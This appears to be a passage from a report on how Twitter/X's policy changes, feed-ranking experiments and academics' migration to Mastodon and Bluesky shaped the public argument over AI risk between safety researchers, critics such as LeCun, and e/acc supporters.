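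The argument had also regressed. In the Facebook thread, LeCun had compared AI with corporations, and Russell had answered that fossil-fuel companies pursued a fixed goal and had outwitted the rest of humanity over climate change. LeCun made the comparison again in 2023, though the 2019 copy of that thread was still online and easy to find. This time a LessWrong commenter brought up oil companies under the copied posts.

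The argument improved on the forum, but only one side took part. Several commenters called LeCun a troll or suggested that his salary kept him from understanding. Others pleaded for more charity towards him as a Turing Award winner who had at least sketched a design for controllable AI. The member who had made the copy called the corporate-law argument nonsense and promised not to cover LeCun again unless his views or importance changed substantially.

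LeCun's views didn't change. In June 2023 he told reporters in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat was "preposterously ridiculous", and that if people realise a system isn't safe, "you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). In May 2026 he was still warning that talk of extinction made some high school students depressed (Axios, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

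Arguments could go better when people debated live and had more time. The programmer George Hotz debated Yudkowsky on video in August 2023. Hotz, writing as geohot (2023) in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, was pleased that they had found an empirical disagreement. They disagreed about the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Yudkowsky thought superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate, and Hotz thought they wouldn't. If Yudkowsky is right, people can't count on rival AIs to keep each other in check.

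In a formal, moderated debate in Toronto that June, Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. An EA Forum member afterwards listed five ways in which the two sides had talked past each other, so Twitter was not the only cause of this habit. Of the main participants in the 2019 exchange, Bengio had changed his position most clearly. He had been the mediator in 2019, and he has said that ChatGPT was the main reason he changed his mind.

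### The rise of e/acc

Effective accelerationism, whose name was a joke about effective altruism, began in 2022 with a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts. The best known was Based Beff Jezos. In December 2023, journalists identified its owner as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Supporters held that technological growth was the main source of human welfare and that slowing it would do more harm than AI itself. They also warned that safety rules would let a few governments and companies control AI. Many added the abbreviation "e/acc" to their display names, so it appeared beside everything they posted. Some people who wanted a pause in AI development added a pause symbol to theirs.

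The movement soon gained powerful supporters, including the investor Marc Andreessen, who adopted its label. In October 2023 he published a manifesto that listed two of the pseudonymous accounts among its "patron saints".

LeCun wasn't part of e/acc, but he made a similar charge that month. In a thread on X that Futurism quoted, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" and of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). In another post, which Muffett copied in *It’s nice to see Ciaran Martin RTing Yann LeCun on AI Doomerism*, he set out a "Doomer's Delusion" that starts from the belief that AI will probably kill everyone and goes on to monopoly, kill switches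 and a ban on open-source AI.

Whether safety rules would entrench large companies is a serious question, and many people who fear AI worry about it too. But the answer has no bearing on how likely AI is to escape control. LeCun had been arguing with Russell about objectives and safeguards in 2019, but by late 2023 much of his argument was about his opponents' motives and policies.

One LessWrong member worried that a culture war with e/acc was setting in, centred on Twitter but spreading to other sites and real life, and that it would damage the community's judgement. The member proposed that LessWrong members who posted on Twitter should correct bad arguments by anyone, including their allies. Someone else replied that members should stay off Twitter altogether, because no meaningful exchange was possible there and the temptation to answer Jezos was too great.

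Arguing on Twitter also took up attention. In March 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope posted a long technical reply to Yudkowsky on LessWrong, and Yudkowsky first responded that it was "kinda long". A commenter objected that e/acc supporters on Twitter were easier and probably more fun to pick on, but would never be convinced, while Pope might be. Others replied that Yudkowsky had engaged properly with critics many times before.

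### What the tweet counts can and can't show

A handful of quarrels can't represent what ordinary users said in millions of posts. Researchers have counted tweets about AI several times, but they mostly didn't record who was replying to whom.

*Tweeting AI* (Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati, 2017) compared about 200,000 tweets by 33,000 users, all from February 2017, with the timelines of thirty people whom IBM had named as AI influencers. Both groups were more positive than negative, but the influencers were 38 percent more negative than the general users. This isn't good evidence that the influencers feared AI more, because the researchers selected the general users' tweets by AI hashtags but collected the influencers' whole timelines, which included posts about other subjects.

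The paper also reports that general users' tweets spread more widely, because 63 percent of them were retweeted at least once, against 35 percent of the experts' tweets. But the experts' tweets had a higher average, about 40 retweets against 19, because a few posts by famous people spread very widely. One expert tweet had more than 31,000 retweets, while the median expert tweet had none.

IBM's 2017 list of AI influencers included Musk, the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Alec Radford, who later led the work on GPT-2. It left out LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Gebru and Yudkowsky, which suggests that being considered an AI influencer had little to do with the argument over AI safety.

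*Mapping AI Ethics Narratives* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) covered a much longer period, using 539,743 English tweets from 2015 to 2022 with hashtags such as #EthicalAI, or about 185 a day. There was a steady public conversation under the name of AI ethics well before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. But the researchers didn't search for safety or alignment hashtags, and people rarely put hashtags on replies in the middle of an argument, so many exchanges between the two fields are probably missing.

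In *Visualizing the Evolution of Twitter (X.com) Conversations*, Jess and Bayhan (2024) recorded who replied to, mentioned or retweeted whom in conversations about the pause letter. They left out quote posts because an added comment can reverse the meaning of the original, so their network is missing any criticism made that way.

### Contact without much conversation

In 2022 a member of the EA Forum collected twenty critiques of AI safety from Twitter and warned that such tweets were influential and circulated widely among researchers who make AI more capable. A commenter doubted that a typical machine-learning researcher would see any of them except the posts by Giada Pistilli, an ethicist, and Talia Ringer, a computer scientist. The commenter thought the rest looked more like in-jokes from the edges of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and added that what typical researchers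 thought of AI safety was a separate question. Another reader, who hardly used Twitter, appreciated the list and wanted more like it.

If the commenter was right, safety researchers mistook some criticism from people close to them for the opinion of their field. Neither side had data on who saw the tweets, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that AI safety and AI ethics researchers make about each other. Ethics researchers accuse the safety side of relying on speculation, drawing money and attention away from existing harms, and ignoring expertise other than its own. Safety researchers complain that their critics use insults in place of arguments and dismiss catastrophic risks without good reason. Yet both groups distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules. The paper attributes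 the tension to differences in disciplines and values as well as in estimates of the danger, and notes that in many cases the communities "have not substantively interacted". Later studies of citations and co-authorship measure this separation directly.

Twitter therefore can't have created the division between safety and ethics, although social media posts made it more visible after the pause letter. The case that Twitter hardened camps is strongest for e/acc, which developed there and whose name appeared on every post by its supporters. The case is weaker for LeCun, who became more hostile between 2019 and 2023 but expressed much the same view of AI risk on Facebook, on Twitter and to reporters.

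Twitter brought critics and safety researchers into contact. LeCun and Yudkowsky, for example, answered each other there in front of a large audience. Twitter was much worse at helping the two sides identify exactly what they disagreed about. In the cases on record, that happened in a Facebook thread with a good mediator, in a live debate, and in the comments on LessWrong after one side had left.

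## Rule changes at Twitter after October 2022 and experiments on its feed

When LeCun and Yudkowsky argued on Twitter in April 2023, Musk had owned the company for six months and was changing the rules that determined who would see an exchange like theirs. These changes, including later ones at X, matter most for argument:

- **24 November 2022:** Musk announces an "amnesty" for suspended accounts after polling users.
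- **December 2022:** Twitter relaunches its $8 subscription, which buys a blue check mark and soon also a higher place for the subscriber's replies.
- **18 December 2022:** Twitter's support account announces a ban on posts that direct people to Mastodon, Facebook and several other networks. The company drops the rule within about a day.
- **January 2023:** The app starts opening on the ranked "For You" feed.
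- **February 2023:** Twitter's developer account announces the end of free data access. Subscribers can now write posts of 4,000 characters, and by summer 25,000.
- **April 2023:** For a few days, Twitter stops users from liking, retweeting or answering posts that link to the newsletter site Substack. It also removes the old check marks, so only subscribers and a few exempt accounts have one.
- **March 2024:** X introduces Articles, a format for long texts with headings and pictures, for its highest-paying subscribers.
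- **November 2024:** X lets blocked users read the public posts of the people who blocked them.
- **January 2025:** Musk says that the feed pushes too much negativity and that X will adjust it.
- **January to November 2026:** X publishes the code of its new Grok-based feed and then changes the ranking several times.

### Whose replies come first

The order of replies matters most under busy posts. When a post has five hundred replies, most readers see only the top few, and Twitter boosts subscribers' replies in the ranking. If the researcher from the earlier example corrects a famous critic without subscribing, her correction may appear below dozens of jokes from subscribers. She can buy the same boost for $8 a month, so the rule doesn't favour one side of the AI debate as such, but it helps whichever side has more people willing to pay for visibility.

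The old check mark meant that Twitter had confirmed the identity of a well-known person or organisation, which helped outsiders tell an OpenAI employee from an impersonator. The European Commission later found that the paid mark deceives users and exposes them to impersonation fraud (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). Academics had complained about paid promotion well before that, including Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, who said it had made trolling and misinformation worse (Times Higher Education, *Void left by decline of academic Twitter ‘will be hard to fill’*, 2023).

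Restoring suspended accounts probably had a more indirect effect. Some of the returning users had lost their accounts for harassment, and researchers who expect abusive replies may post less. This could matter most for AI ethics researchers, some of whom had already been attacked online. No one seems to have measured this effect among people who argue about AI.

The blocking change was milder than Musk's original plan. In 2023 he said he would remove blocking altogether, which Yates told Times Higher Education could be "the last straw". Under the rule that X introduced, a blocked user still can't reply, but can read the posts and circulate screenshots of them. This is clearly worse than the old rule for someone being harassed, but it has one advantage in an argument, because a blocked critic can check what the other person wrote.

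### Links to essays on other sites

Links matter more to AI safety writers than to most users, because their full argument is often on LessWrong or a blog. Twitter's two outright restrictions on links were short. If the December 2022 rule had lasted, people leaving for Mastodon couldn't have told their followers where to find them. The Substack restriction let writers post their links but stopped readers from passing them on, which for most newsletters was nearly as limiting as a ban on posting them.

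Ranking has probably reduced the number of people who see links more than either restriction did. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranked feed would have shown each participant and the ten most recent tweets from the participant's chronological feed. The paper's table gives an average of 0.40 links for the chronological tweets and 0.11 for the ranked ones, a fall of nearly three quarters, although the text describes the number as almost halved.

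Part of the gap arises because many links come from news organisations, which post all day and so fill a chronological feed. Reuters appeared 532 times in the chronological sample and 14 times in the ranked one. A feed that limits frequent posters will therefore show fewer links even if it doesn't penalise links. An earlier audit with eight dummy accounts, which Milli and colleagues cite, had found the same pattern before Musk bought the company.

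In October 2023 Musk defended X's treatment of links. He explained on X that links got less attention because people who clicked away spent less time on the site, and he recommended posting long texts there directly. A year later he advised users to describe the content in the main post and put the link in a reply. This protects the post's reach but separates the claim from the argument for it, so a critic who quotes the main post shows followers a summary with no link.

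Some of the results show up in websites' visitor statistics. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, reported at the end of 2025 that Twitter had once sent it more readers than any source except search engines, but that this traffic had "largely ceased to exist". LinkedIn now sent it the most visitors of any social network, and Bluesky sent about 40 percent as many. All social media together still brought in very little compared with search engines and direct visits, even after search referrals had fallen by 17 percent in a year.

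Those figures could reflect a feed that hides links, an audience that has left X, or authors who have stopped posting there. They also come from one blog whose readers work in publishing. LessWrong had record usage in the same year, so whatever happened to links on X didn't keep readers away from the forum.

Long posts and Articles let paying users publish a full argument on X, so readers don't have to rely on a two-sentence summary. Since 2023, our researcher's whole objection has fitted into a single post. A critic who quotes it now includes the whole text, which readers can expand with a tap. But the replies stay on X, separate from the previous work on LessWrong, whose members can't vote on them or find them through the forum's archive.

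### How X has changed the ranking since 2025

In July 2026, X tried to reduce arguments between strangers by showing users' posts more often to their "mutuals", the people they follow who also follow them. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that the algorithm had been missing this information, and that without it replies had felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*). He also expected the change to help users form clusters around shared interests.

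AI safety researchers who follow each other should therefore see more of each other's replies. They may also see fewer from e/acc supporters, unless the two groups follow each other. The same adjustment would make threads calmer and reduce researchers' contact with critics.

In October 2026 Musk announced models that better predict how long people will look at a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). This could help long posts, both careful ones and rants, because many people who finish a long post never press a button such as like or repost. The effect on actual feeds is uncertain.

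The most detailed account of the latest weights comes from a user, Peter Mick, who reads each release of X's code with the help of Claude. According to Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like now counts for 0.708 points and a reply between mutuals for 20. A reader's choice of "not interested" costs 55.72. At those weights, a 1.3 percent chance of "not interested" cancels out a certain like:

0.013 × 55.72 ≈ 0.72

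If he is right, this works against the advantage provocative posts had under the 2023 weights. A technical objection shown to people with no interest in alignment would now lose points quickly and stay within its own circle. Mick also reports that X has started labelling posts that fish for replies. Another part of the code, so far switched off, would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70 percent if the post drew unusually many reposts or link clicks. X calls this signal "negativity", but a link to a good essay could also trigger it.

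These are one person's readings, and Mick notes that at least one relevant switch isn't in the public code. The published code may also differ from what X runs on its servers. According to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), Musk promised on 15 July 2026 to publish all of the site's code after a security review and to invite outsiders to check that it matches the running system.

### What the ranked feed selected in 2023

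Experiments avoid this difficulty because they measure what users see. In the study by Milli and colleagues, the 806 Americans rated tweets from both of their feeds, mixed in random order. They judged how angry or happy each author sounded, how the tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

Ranking raised the anger in the tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, measured against the variation between users' chronological feeds. In the ranked feed, 62 percent of political tweets expressed some anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological feed. Hostility in the tweets towards the other political side rose by 0.24 standard deviations, and participants felt somewhat worse about that side after reading the ranked tweets.

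The ranked feed also showed left-leaning users more from their opponents, doubling the right-leaning share of the political tweets they saw from 8 to 16 percent. For right-leaning users, the left-leaning share was 21 percent in both feeds. This resembles the recorded AI exchanges, where Twitter brought opponents into contact, but often on bad terms.

The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets that each participant said they wanted. It was less angry, mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with millions might find more polite tweets from the other side.

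The Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded, paid for the study, and the result bears on his 2019 argument with LeCun about badly chosen objectives. Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking tweets to maximise engagement made people spend more time on the site, but participants valued the political tweets it selected less than those in their chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. LeCun could still reply, as he did in 2019, that a company can correct an objective once it notices the harm.

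The median tweet in the ranked feed was about 15 hours old, compared with an hour and a half in the chronological feed, so ranking gives a good post more time to reach readers. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the ranked sample, about 8 percent of the total, and 151 times in the chronological sample. No other account had a comparable boost. Musk denied a report that Twitter had altered its code to promote him. He is also a prominent voice on AI risk and now runs an AI company, so his posts may have had an advantage in that debate too.

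The study covered only two weeks, its participants were mostly young and left-leaning, and answering questions about each tweet is different from scrolling past it. It shows which tweets the feed selected, but not whether seeing such tweets for months changes people.

### Seven weeks with the feed on or off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested that question in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed, X's default.

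About 1,200 participants had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure of policy and current events. For example, 25 percent of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

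The researchers think this is because the feed changed whom people followed. Among participants who shared their follow lists, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who hadn't switched. Users who go back to a chronological feed keep following the accounts they found while using the ranked one. The ranked feed also showed 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations and 27 percent more from political activists.

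Who follows whom therefore depends partly on the ranking, and so does any map of the AI debate drawn from follows. If two AI researchers follow the same e/acc account, they may share an interest in it, or X may have shown both of them its posts.

The difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off is less certain than either effect alone. People who choose a chronological feed may react differently from those who accept the default, and the researchers could adjust only for differences they had measured. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed.

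Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 tweet ratings. People can feel worse about a group right after reading an angry tweet without a lasting change in how they feel, especially when the same feed also shows more entertainment.

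### Moving hostile posts up or down

The third experiment singled out hostile posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their ranked feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence, and marked any post that expressed at least four of them.

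The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For a week after that, it moved the marked posts down in one group's feeds and added more of them to another's. Each group had its own control group. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, stressed to Northeastern University that the extension didn't delete any posts.

On a scale from 0 to 100, the group that saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than its control group, and the group that saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than its own. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public feeling, which makes a difference of about two points sound larger. Both estimates have wide margins of error that come close to zero. But the shifts were in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them, and most participants hadn't noticed any effect of the extension.

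Participants' anger and sadness changed by about four or five points out of 100 while they used the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference afterwards. The reordering also didn't significantly change how often participants used X or how often they liked and shared posts. If that held over months, X could show people less hostility without losing much of the activity it depends on. But with 1,256 participants, Piccardi and colleagues could have missed small losses that would matter to a company.

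### Applying the results to AI safety

None of the three experiments looked at posts about AI. Their findings about which posts the feed selected probably apply to AI posts too, because the feed predicted reactions in much the same way for every topic. An angry post about a pause in AI development should have had an advantage over a calm one, and text posted directly on X should have done better than a link to LessWrong. A person who spent weeks on the ranked feed probably also ended up following different people.

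The sizes of these effects can't be applied directly to the AI debate. Most participants in the experiments had long-standing loyalties to one of two parties, whereas the AI debate has several overlapping groups, and some members have colleagues or friends in opposing groups. A hostile post might do less damage between people who know each other, or more in a small field where everyone sees it.

The shift towards conservative views is even less useful here, because it doesn't show whether X favours people who fear AI or people who want it built faster, since both write posts that provoke replies. Musk's preferences don't settle the question either, because he has publicly warned about AI risk while also building AI.

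AI researchers may also use X differently from the participants. In the 2023 experiment, people on the chronological feed were more likely to have a college education and to use X for hard news. If researchers resemble them, many could be reading the chronological feed while still depending on the ranked feed to deliver their posts to other users. All three experiments took place before X introduced the Grok-based feed, so they can't show how the 2026 changes work in practice.

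### Research after the end of free data access

Milli and colleagues collected their chronological tweets through Twitter's application programming interface (API), which let outside software download posts, in the same month that Twitter announced the end of free access. Until then, academics had been able to collect millions of tweets for free. The paid plans that followed made collections of that size too expensive for most research budgets, and X's terms forbid scraping, or copying posts from the website automatically.

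This is one reason there is little evidence about the AI debate from the years when it grew most. The AI ethics tweets that Wei and colleagues studied end in 2022. Extending that dataset to cover ChatGPT, the pause letter and the rise of e/acc would now cost far more, if X allowed it at all.

European law requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to do so. Researchers could no longer get the data independently, and X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix this.

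Browser extensions avoid the problem because participants donate their own feeds, but they work badly for studying small groups. If 10,000 of 50 million American users regularly argued about AI safety, a random sample of 5,000 users would contain about one of them. Researchers would have to recruit directly from the AI debate, and they could observe only participants who still use X.

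## Studies that followed academics' accounts out of Twitter

The best records of who left Twitter come from several research teams that compiled lists of known people and tracked their accounts, rather than sampling accounts at random. The lists mostly cover academics in general, and none is specifically of AI safety researchers.

### Social scientists in Musk's first weeks

In *The Vibes Are Off*, Bisbee and Munger followed about 15,700 Twitter accounts of US-based economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists. They began compiling the list in early 2021, well before Musk bought Twitter. For each day, they counted how many of the accounts posted and how many tweets those accounts wrote.

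Academics' activity on Twitter had been declining since 2021 and fell sharply in November 2022. Because academics always tweet less around the winter holidays, Bisbee and Munger compared each account's tweets in every week of 2022 with its tweets in the same week of 2021. The drop after the takeover was still the second largest of the year. The first week of January had a larger one because the riot at the US Capitol had increased tweeting in that week of 2021.

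Bisbee and Munger also searched statistically for the date on which behaviour changed, without using the date of Musk's purchase. In 71.5 percent of random subsamples, the estimated date was 18 November, three weeks after he took over. On 19 November Musk announced that Donald Trump could return to Twitter, which Bisbee and Munger think was the last straw for many academics. They chose this explanation after seeing the date, and at least one other is possible, because hundreds of Twitter employees had resigned on 17 November and many users expected the site to collapse.

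Prominent accounts cut back most. After adjusting for the general trend, academics with the old verified check mark wrote roughly 5.5 percent fewer original tweets after 19 November, and those without it wrote 2.5 percent fewer. Quote posts fell by about 6 and 3 percent, respectively. Bisbee and Munger suggest that well-known scholars held back their own words in particular because posting could look like an endorsement of Musk's Twitter. Their results support this less clearly than they imply, because the extra fall in retweets among verified accounts was almost as large as the extra fall in original tweets, although the retweet estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

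If prominent people in the AI debate behaved the same way, Twitter lost some of the posts that start arguments or carry them to a new audience. But these are small reductions in how much people wrote, and they don't show how many left for good. The study would be hard to extend past early 2023 because it relied on free data access, which Twitter then ended.

### Two groups that joined Mastodon

Mastodon was the first alternative that academics tried in large numbers. In *Straddling Two Platforms*, Peña-Fernández, Larrondo-Ureta and Morales-i-Gras (2025) searched Twitter profiles for Mastodon addresses in November 2022 and identified 19,919 people with accounts on both sites. The main clusters were academics, journalists and activists in the United States and Europe. Three quarters of the whole group had registered on Mastodon between 27 October and 22 November.

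Hardly any of the people who joined Mastodon stopped tweeting in the first month. In a subsample of about 2,000, 98.5 percent tweeted in the 30 days before they joined and 99.1 percent in the 30 days after. The average number of tweets fell only from 478 to 452. However, people may take longer than a month to stop using Twitter, and the search would have missed anyone who had already deleted their account.

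Academics tended to move with their colleagues. Most of the main Mastodon clusters drew over 70 percent of their members from a single Twitter cluster, and for German university professors the figure was 95 percent. But they didn't reconnect with everyone. Those who joined in the main wave averaged 15 connections to each other on Twitter and 9 on Mastodon. Their network split into 1,141 communities on Mastodon, compared with 278 on Twitter.

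*The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter* (Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer, 2024) followed a more committed group of 7,542 academics for a year. They had all added themselves to public lists of scholars on Mastodon by the start of November 2022. That month, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon. By October 2023, only 2,398 did, about a third.

Wang and colleagues concluded that most of these academics returned to Twitter. They could match 3,131 of the academics to Twitter accounts, and 79.7 percent of those had tweeted after 1 November 2023. About 40 percent were still tweeting and had also used Mastodon for more than seven months. Only 7.4 percent had stayed on Mastodon that long and either stopped tweeting or locked their Twitter accounts.

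"Returned" is probably too strong, because the researchers had only the date of each person's latest tweet. They couldn't distinguish someone who never stopped tweeting from someone who left for ten months and came back. A single tweet was enough for a person to count as active. The matched group also excluded people who had deleted their Twitter accounts, which raises the share who seem to have stayed.

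Academics with larger Twitter followings gave up on Mastodon sooner, other things being equal, and those on a server devoted to their subject lasted longer. Information-security researchers mostly gathered on one server, infosec.exchange, and 41 percent of them were still posting after eleven months, compared with about a quarter of the whole group. The most enthusiastic people may have sought out such servers, so the server itself may explain only part of the difference.

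At least two of the specialised servers were for people interested in AI. Sigmoid.social was for AI researchers in general, and dair-community.social belonged to the institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. Neither had more than 100 of the academics, and the study gives no separate retention figures for them. The paper lists no specialised server for AI safety, so safety researchers who joined Mastodon would have had to find each other on general servers, while AI ethics researchers had an obvious place to gather on dair-community.social.

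### How Bluesky grew

Bluesky grew in bursts. Seckin, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Bluesky*, traced four of them in 2024:

- **February:** Bluesky opened to everyone, and most of the new accounts posted in Japanese.
- **August and September:** A Brazilian court order blocked X, and nearly half a million people, mostly Portuguese speakers, joined Bluesky shortly afterwards.
- **October:** X announced its weaker blocking rule, and a wave of English speakers arrived.
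- **November:** The US election brought a slower but longer-lasting wave.

Bluesky had three million users when it opened to the public and 25.9 million by December 2024, according to Adleyba and Varol. It reached 30 million accounts at the end of January 2025. Dina (2026) reported in *Bluesky launches group chats and pivots to communities as growth stalls* that it had 44.8 million by June 2026.

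Many of these people didn't stay. Most of the Brazilians who joined probably went back to X after the block ended on 8 October 2024. In early 2025 about 15 percent of Bluesky accounts were active on a given day, which would be around 4.5 million. In July 2026 the app had about 3 million daily users, according to estimates Slashdot quoted. The two figures come from different methods, so the exact size of the fall is unclear.

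X remains far larger. The market-research firm behind the 2026 estimate put X's monthly app users at about 302 million that June, while SpaceX, which owns X, reports 550 million. Pixel Envy's *X’s Advertising Business Continues to Tank* casts doubt on both figures.

### Matching 276,431 academics to Bluesky

Bluesky lets anyone download its public data, which made a much larger study possible. For *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2026), Quelle, Denker and colleagues searched 16.7 million Bluesky accounts for 276,431 academics who had Twitter accounts. Only 53 percent of those they found used the same handle on both sites. The researchers therefore searched for similar names and profile descriptions, then used a language model to judge whether two profiles belonged to the same person. The model was right in 96 percent of test cases.

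Of the academics studied, 18 percent had opened a Bluesky account by December 2024. Among those who had used Twitter at all since the start of that year, the share was 27 percent.

Both figures are probably too low. In tests, the search for similar profiles found only 87 percent of the known matches, so the paper counts some people who had joined Bluesky as not having joined. The paper also describes its 16.7 million accounts as a complete census up to 10 December 2024, but Bluesky had nearly 26 million users that month, so some academics who joined after the election may be missing.

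Arts and humanities scholars were the most likely to open an account, at 31.3 percent, followed by social scientists at 26.8 percent. The share was 15.7 percent in engineering and computer science, 14.6 percent in the physical sciences and 13.3 percent in medicine and health.

The engineering and computer science category would include many AI researchers, but it is a poor guide to them because it also includes people who design bridges and engines. A separate model in the paper splits the two fields and compares academics who are alike in country, gender, activity and the subjects they tweet about. Computer scientists in that model were about 2 percentage points more likely than engineers to open a Bluesky account, and about 7 points less likely than arts and humanities scholars. The low figure for the combined category seems to come partly from the engineers.

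Tweeting about AI was one of the three strongest predictors of joining Bluesky among the subjects studied. Academics who had tweeted about it were 4.7 percentage points more likely to join than similar academics who hadn't. The difference was also 4.7 points for affirmative action, and it was 5.2 points for Twitter itself. The largest difference for any everyday subject in the model was 2.2 points, for hobbies and crafts.

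This doesn't mean that people worried about AI were leaving. The researchers counted anyone who had ever used a term such as "AI", "machine learning" or "OpenAI" in a tweet, whatever their view of AI, so a radiologist who tweeted about ChatGPT once counts the same as a full-time alignment researcher. The tweets came from an archive collected in January 2023, two months before the pause letter, so the measure misses most of the public argument about extinction. It can't show which side of that argument was more likely to move, or what these academics later wrote about AI on Bluesky.

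Heavy Twitter users were more likely than light users to open a Bluesky account. Those who joined while Bluesky still required an invitation had 59 percent more Twitter followers than those who came later. This need not contradict the Mastodon study, in which a large following made people give up sooner, because that study measured how long people stayed rather than whether they joined. A person with 50,000 Twitter followers has a good reason to open an account on a rival site in case Twitter gets worse, but less reason to post there every week to a few hundred people.

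### Whether colleagues influenced each other

Academics who knew each other often joined Bluesky at about the same time. They could have influenced each other, or they could have acted alike only because people who know each other tend to be similar (homophily). Quelle and colleagues used two methods to try to separate these explanations.

Their first method used the court order that made X unavailable in Brazil on 30 August 2024. The timing of the ban had nothing to do with what academics elsewhere wanted. Of 4,021 Brazilian academics, about 7 percent joined Bluesky in the next 30 days, compared with 0.37 percent of the whole sample. The researchers then looked at 239,917 academics outside Brazil who hadn't yet joined. If people influence each other, those who followed Brazilians should have joined more often than those who followed none, even though X still worked for both groups.

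Before Brazil banned X, academics who followed at least four Brazilians had been joining Bluesky at much the same pace as those who followed none. After the ban, they became more than 7 percent more likely to join than those who followed none, and two thirds of the increase came within a week. The result is less reliable for people whom Brazilians followed, because their behaviour had already begun to differ before the ban.

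Brazil's ban on X is much better evidence of influence than two friends joining Bluesky in the same week, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Someone who follows several Brazilians is more likely to read Brazilian news and may have reacted to the court case. The ban also removed the Brazilians from X, so an academic in Lisbon who wanted to keep talking to them had a stronger reason to join Bluesky than one whose colleague had only opened a second account.

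The second method covered the whole period from 2023 to 2024. For each day, the researchers took academics with a contact who had recently joined Bluesky and paired each with a similar academic who had no such contact. They matched the pairs on 225 characteristics, including country, field, political tweets, number of followers and how many contacts had joined earlier.

An academic whose contact had joined the day before was about twice as likely to join as the other member of the pair. The effect was strongest when the two people followed each other, and mostly disappeared within a week. Without the pairing, the effect would have looked far larger. Among people with more than three contacts who had joined in the past week, similarity accounted for up to 93 percent of the apparent influence.

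Even when doubled, an academic's chance of joining on a given day was small. If 18 percent of academics joined over about 700 days, the average daily chance was roughly 1 in 3,500, and doubling it gives 1 in 1,750. The influence of contacts could add up to a lot only because most academics had many contacts, who joined on different days.

About half of the academics who joined Bluesky did so before February 2024, while newcomers still needed an invite code. A colleague who had just joined may have provided the code as well as the example, so influence also needn't mean persuasion. The pairs also can't account for things that leave no trace on Twitter, such as a group chat in which a whole laboratory agrees to try Bluesky.

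### Simple and complex contagion

Researchers who study how behaviour spreads distinguish two patterns. In simple contagion, each contact who adopts something gives a person a separate chance of adopting it too, as with a cold. If each contact has a chance β of passing it on, the chance that at least one of m contacts does so is

P = 1 − (1 − β)^m

With a hypothetical β of 10 percent, one contact gives a 10 percent chance, two give 19 percent and three give 27 percent, so the first contact raises the chance most.

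In complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour once the share of the people they follow who have adopted it reaches a personal threshold. The average threshold in the simulations by Quelle and colleagues was 14.6 percent. At that threshold, a researcher who follows 200 people joins Bluesky once 30 of them have joined.

Theorists have often expected people to switch social networks through complex contagion, because a network is of little use until one's friends are on it. If they are right, a field such as AI safety would stay on X until a large part of it was ready to move together. If simple contagion is more common, Bluesky accounts can spread through the field without any agreement to move.

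Quelle and colleagues simulated both patterns on the real Twitter follow network, as well as people joining because of outside events or for no visible reason. They trained a program to tell these cases apart and applied it to the academics who had joined Bluesky. It classified 63.6 percent of the moves as simple contagion, 31.8 percent as responses to outside events, 3.6 percent as complex contagion and 1.1 percent as none of these.

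The researchers attribute the result to multi-homing, which means using both platforms at once. People who keep their Twitter accounts give up little by opening a Bluesky account, so they don't need to wait for others to join first. This makes sense, and it would also explain why heavy Twitter users moved readily.

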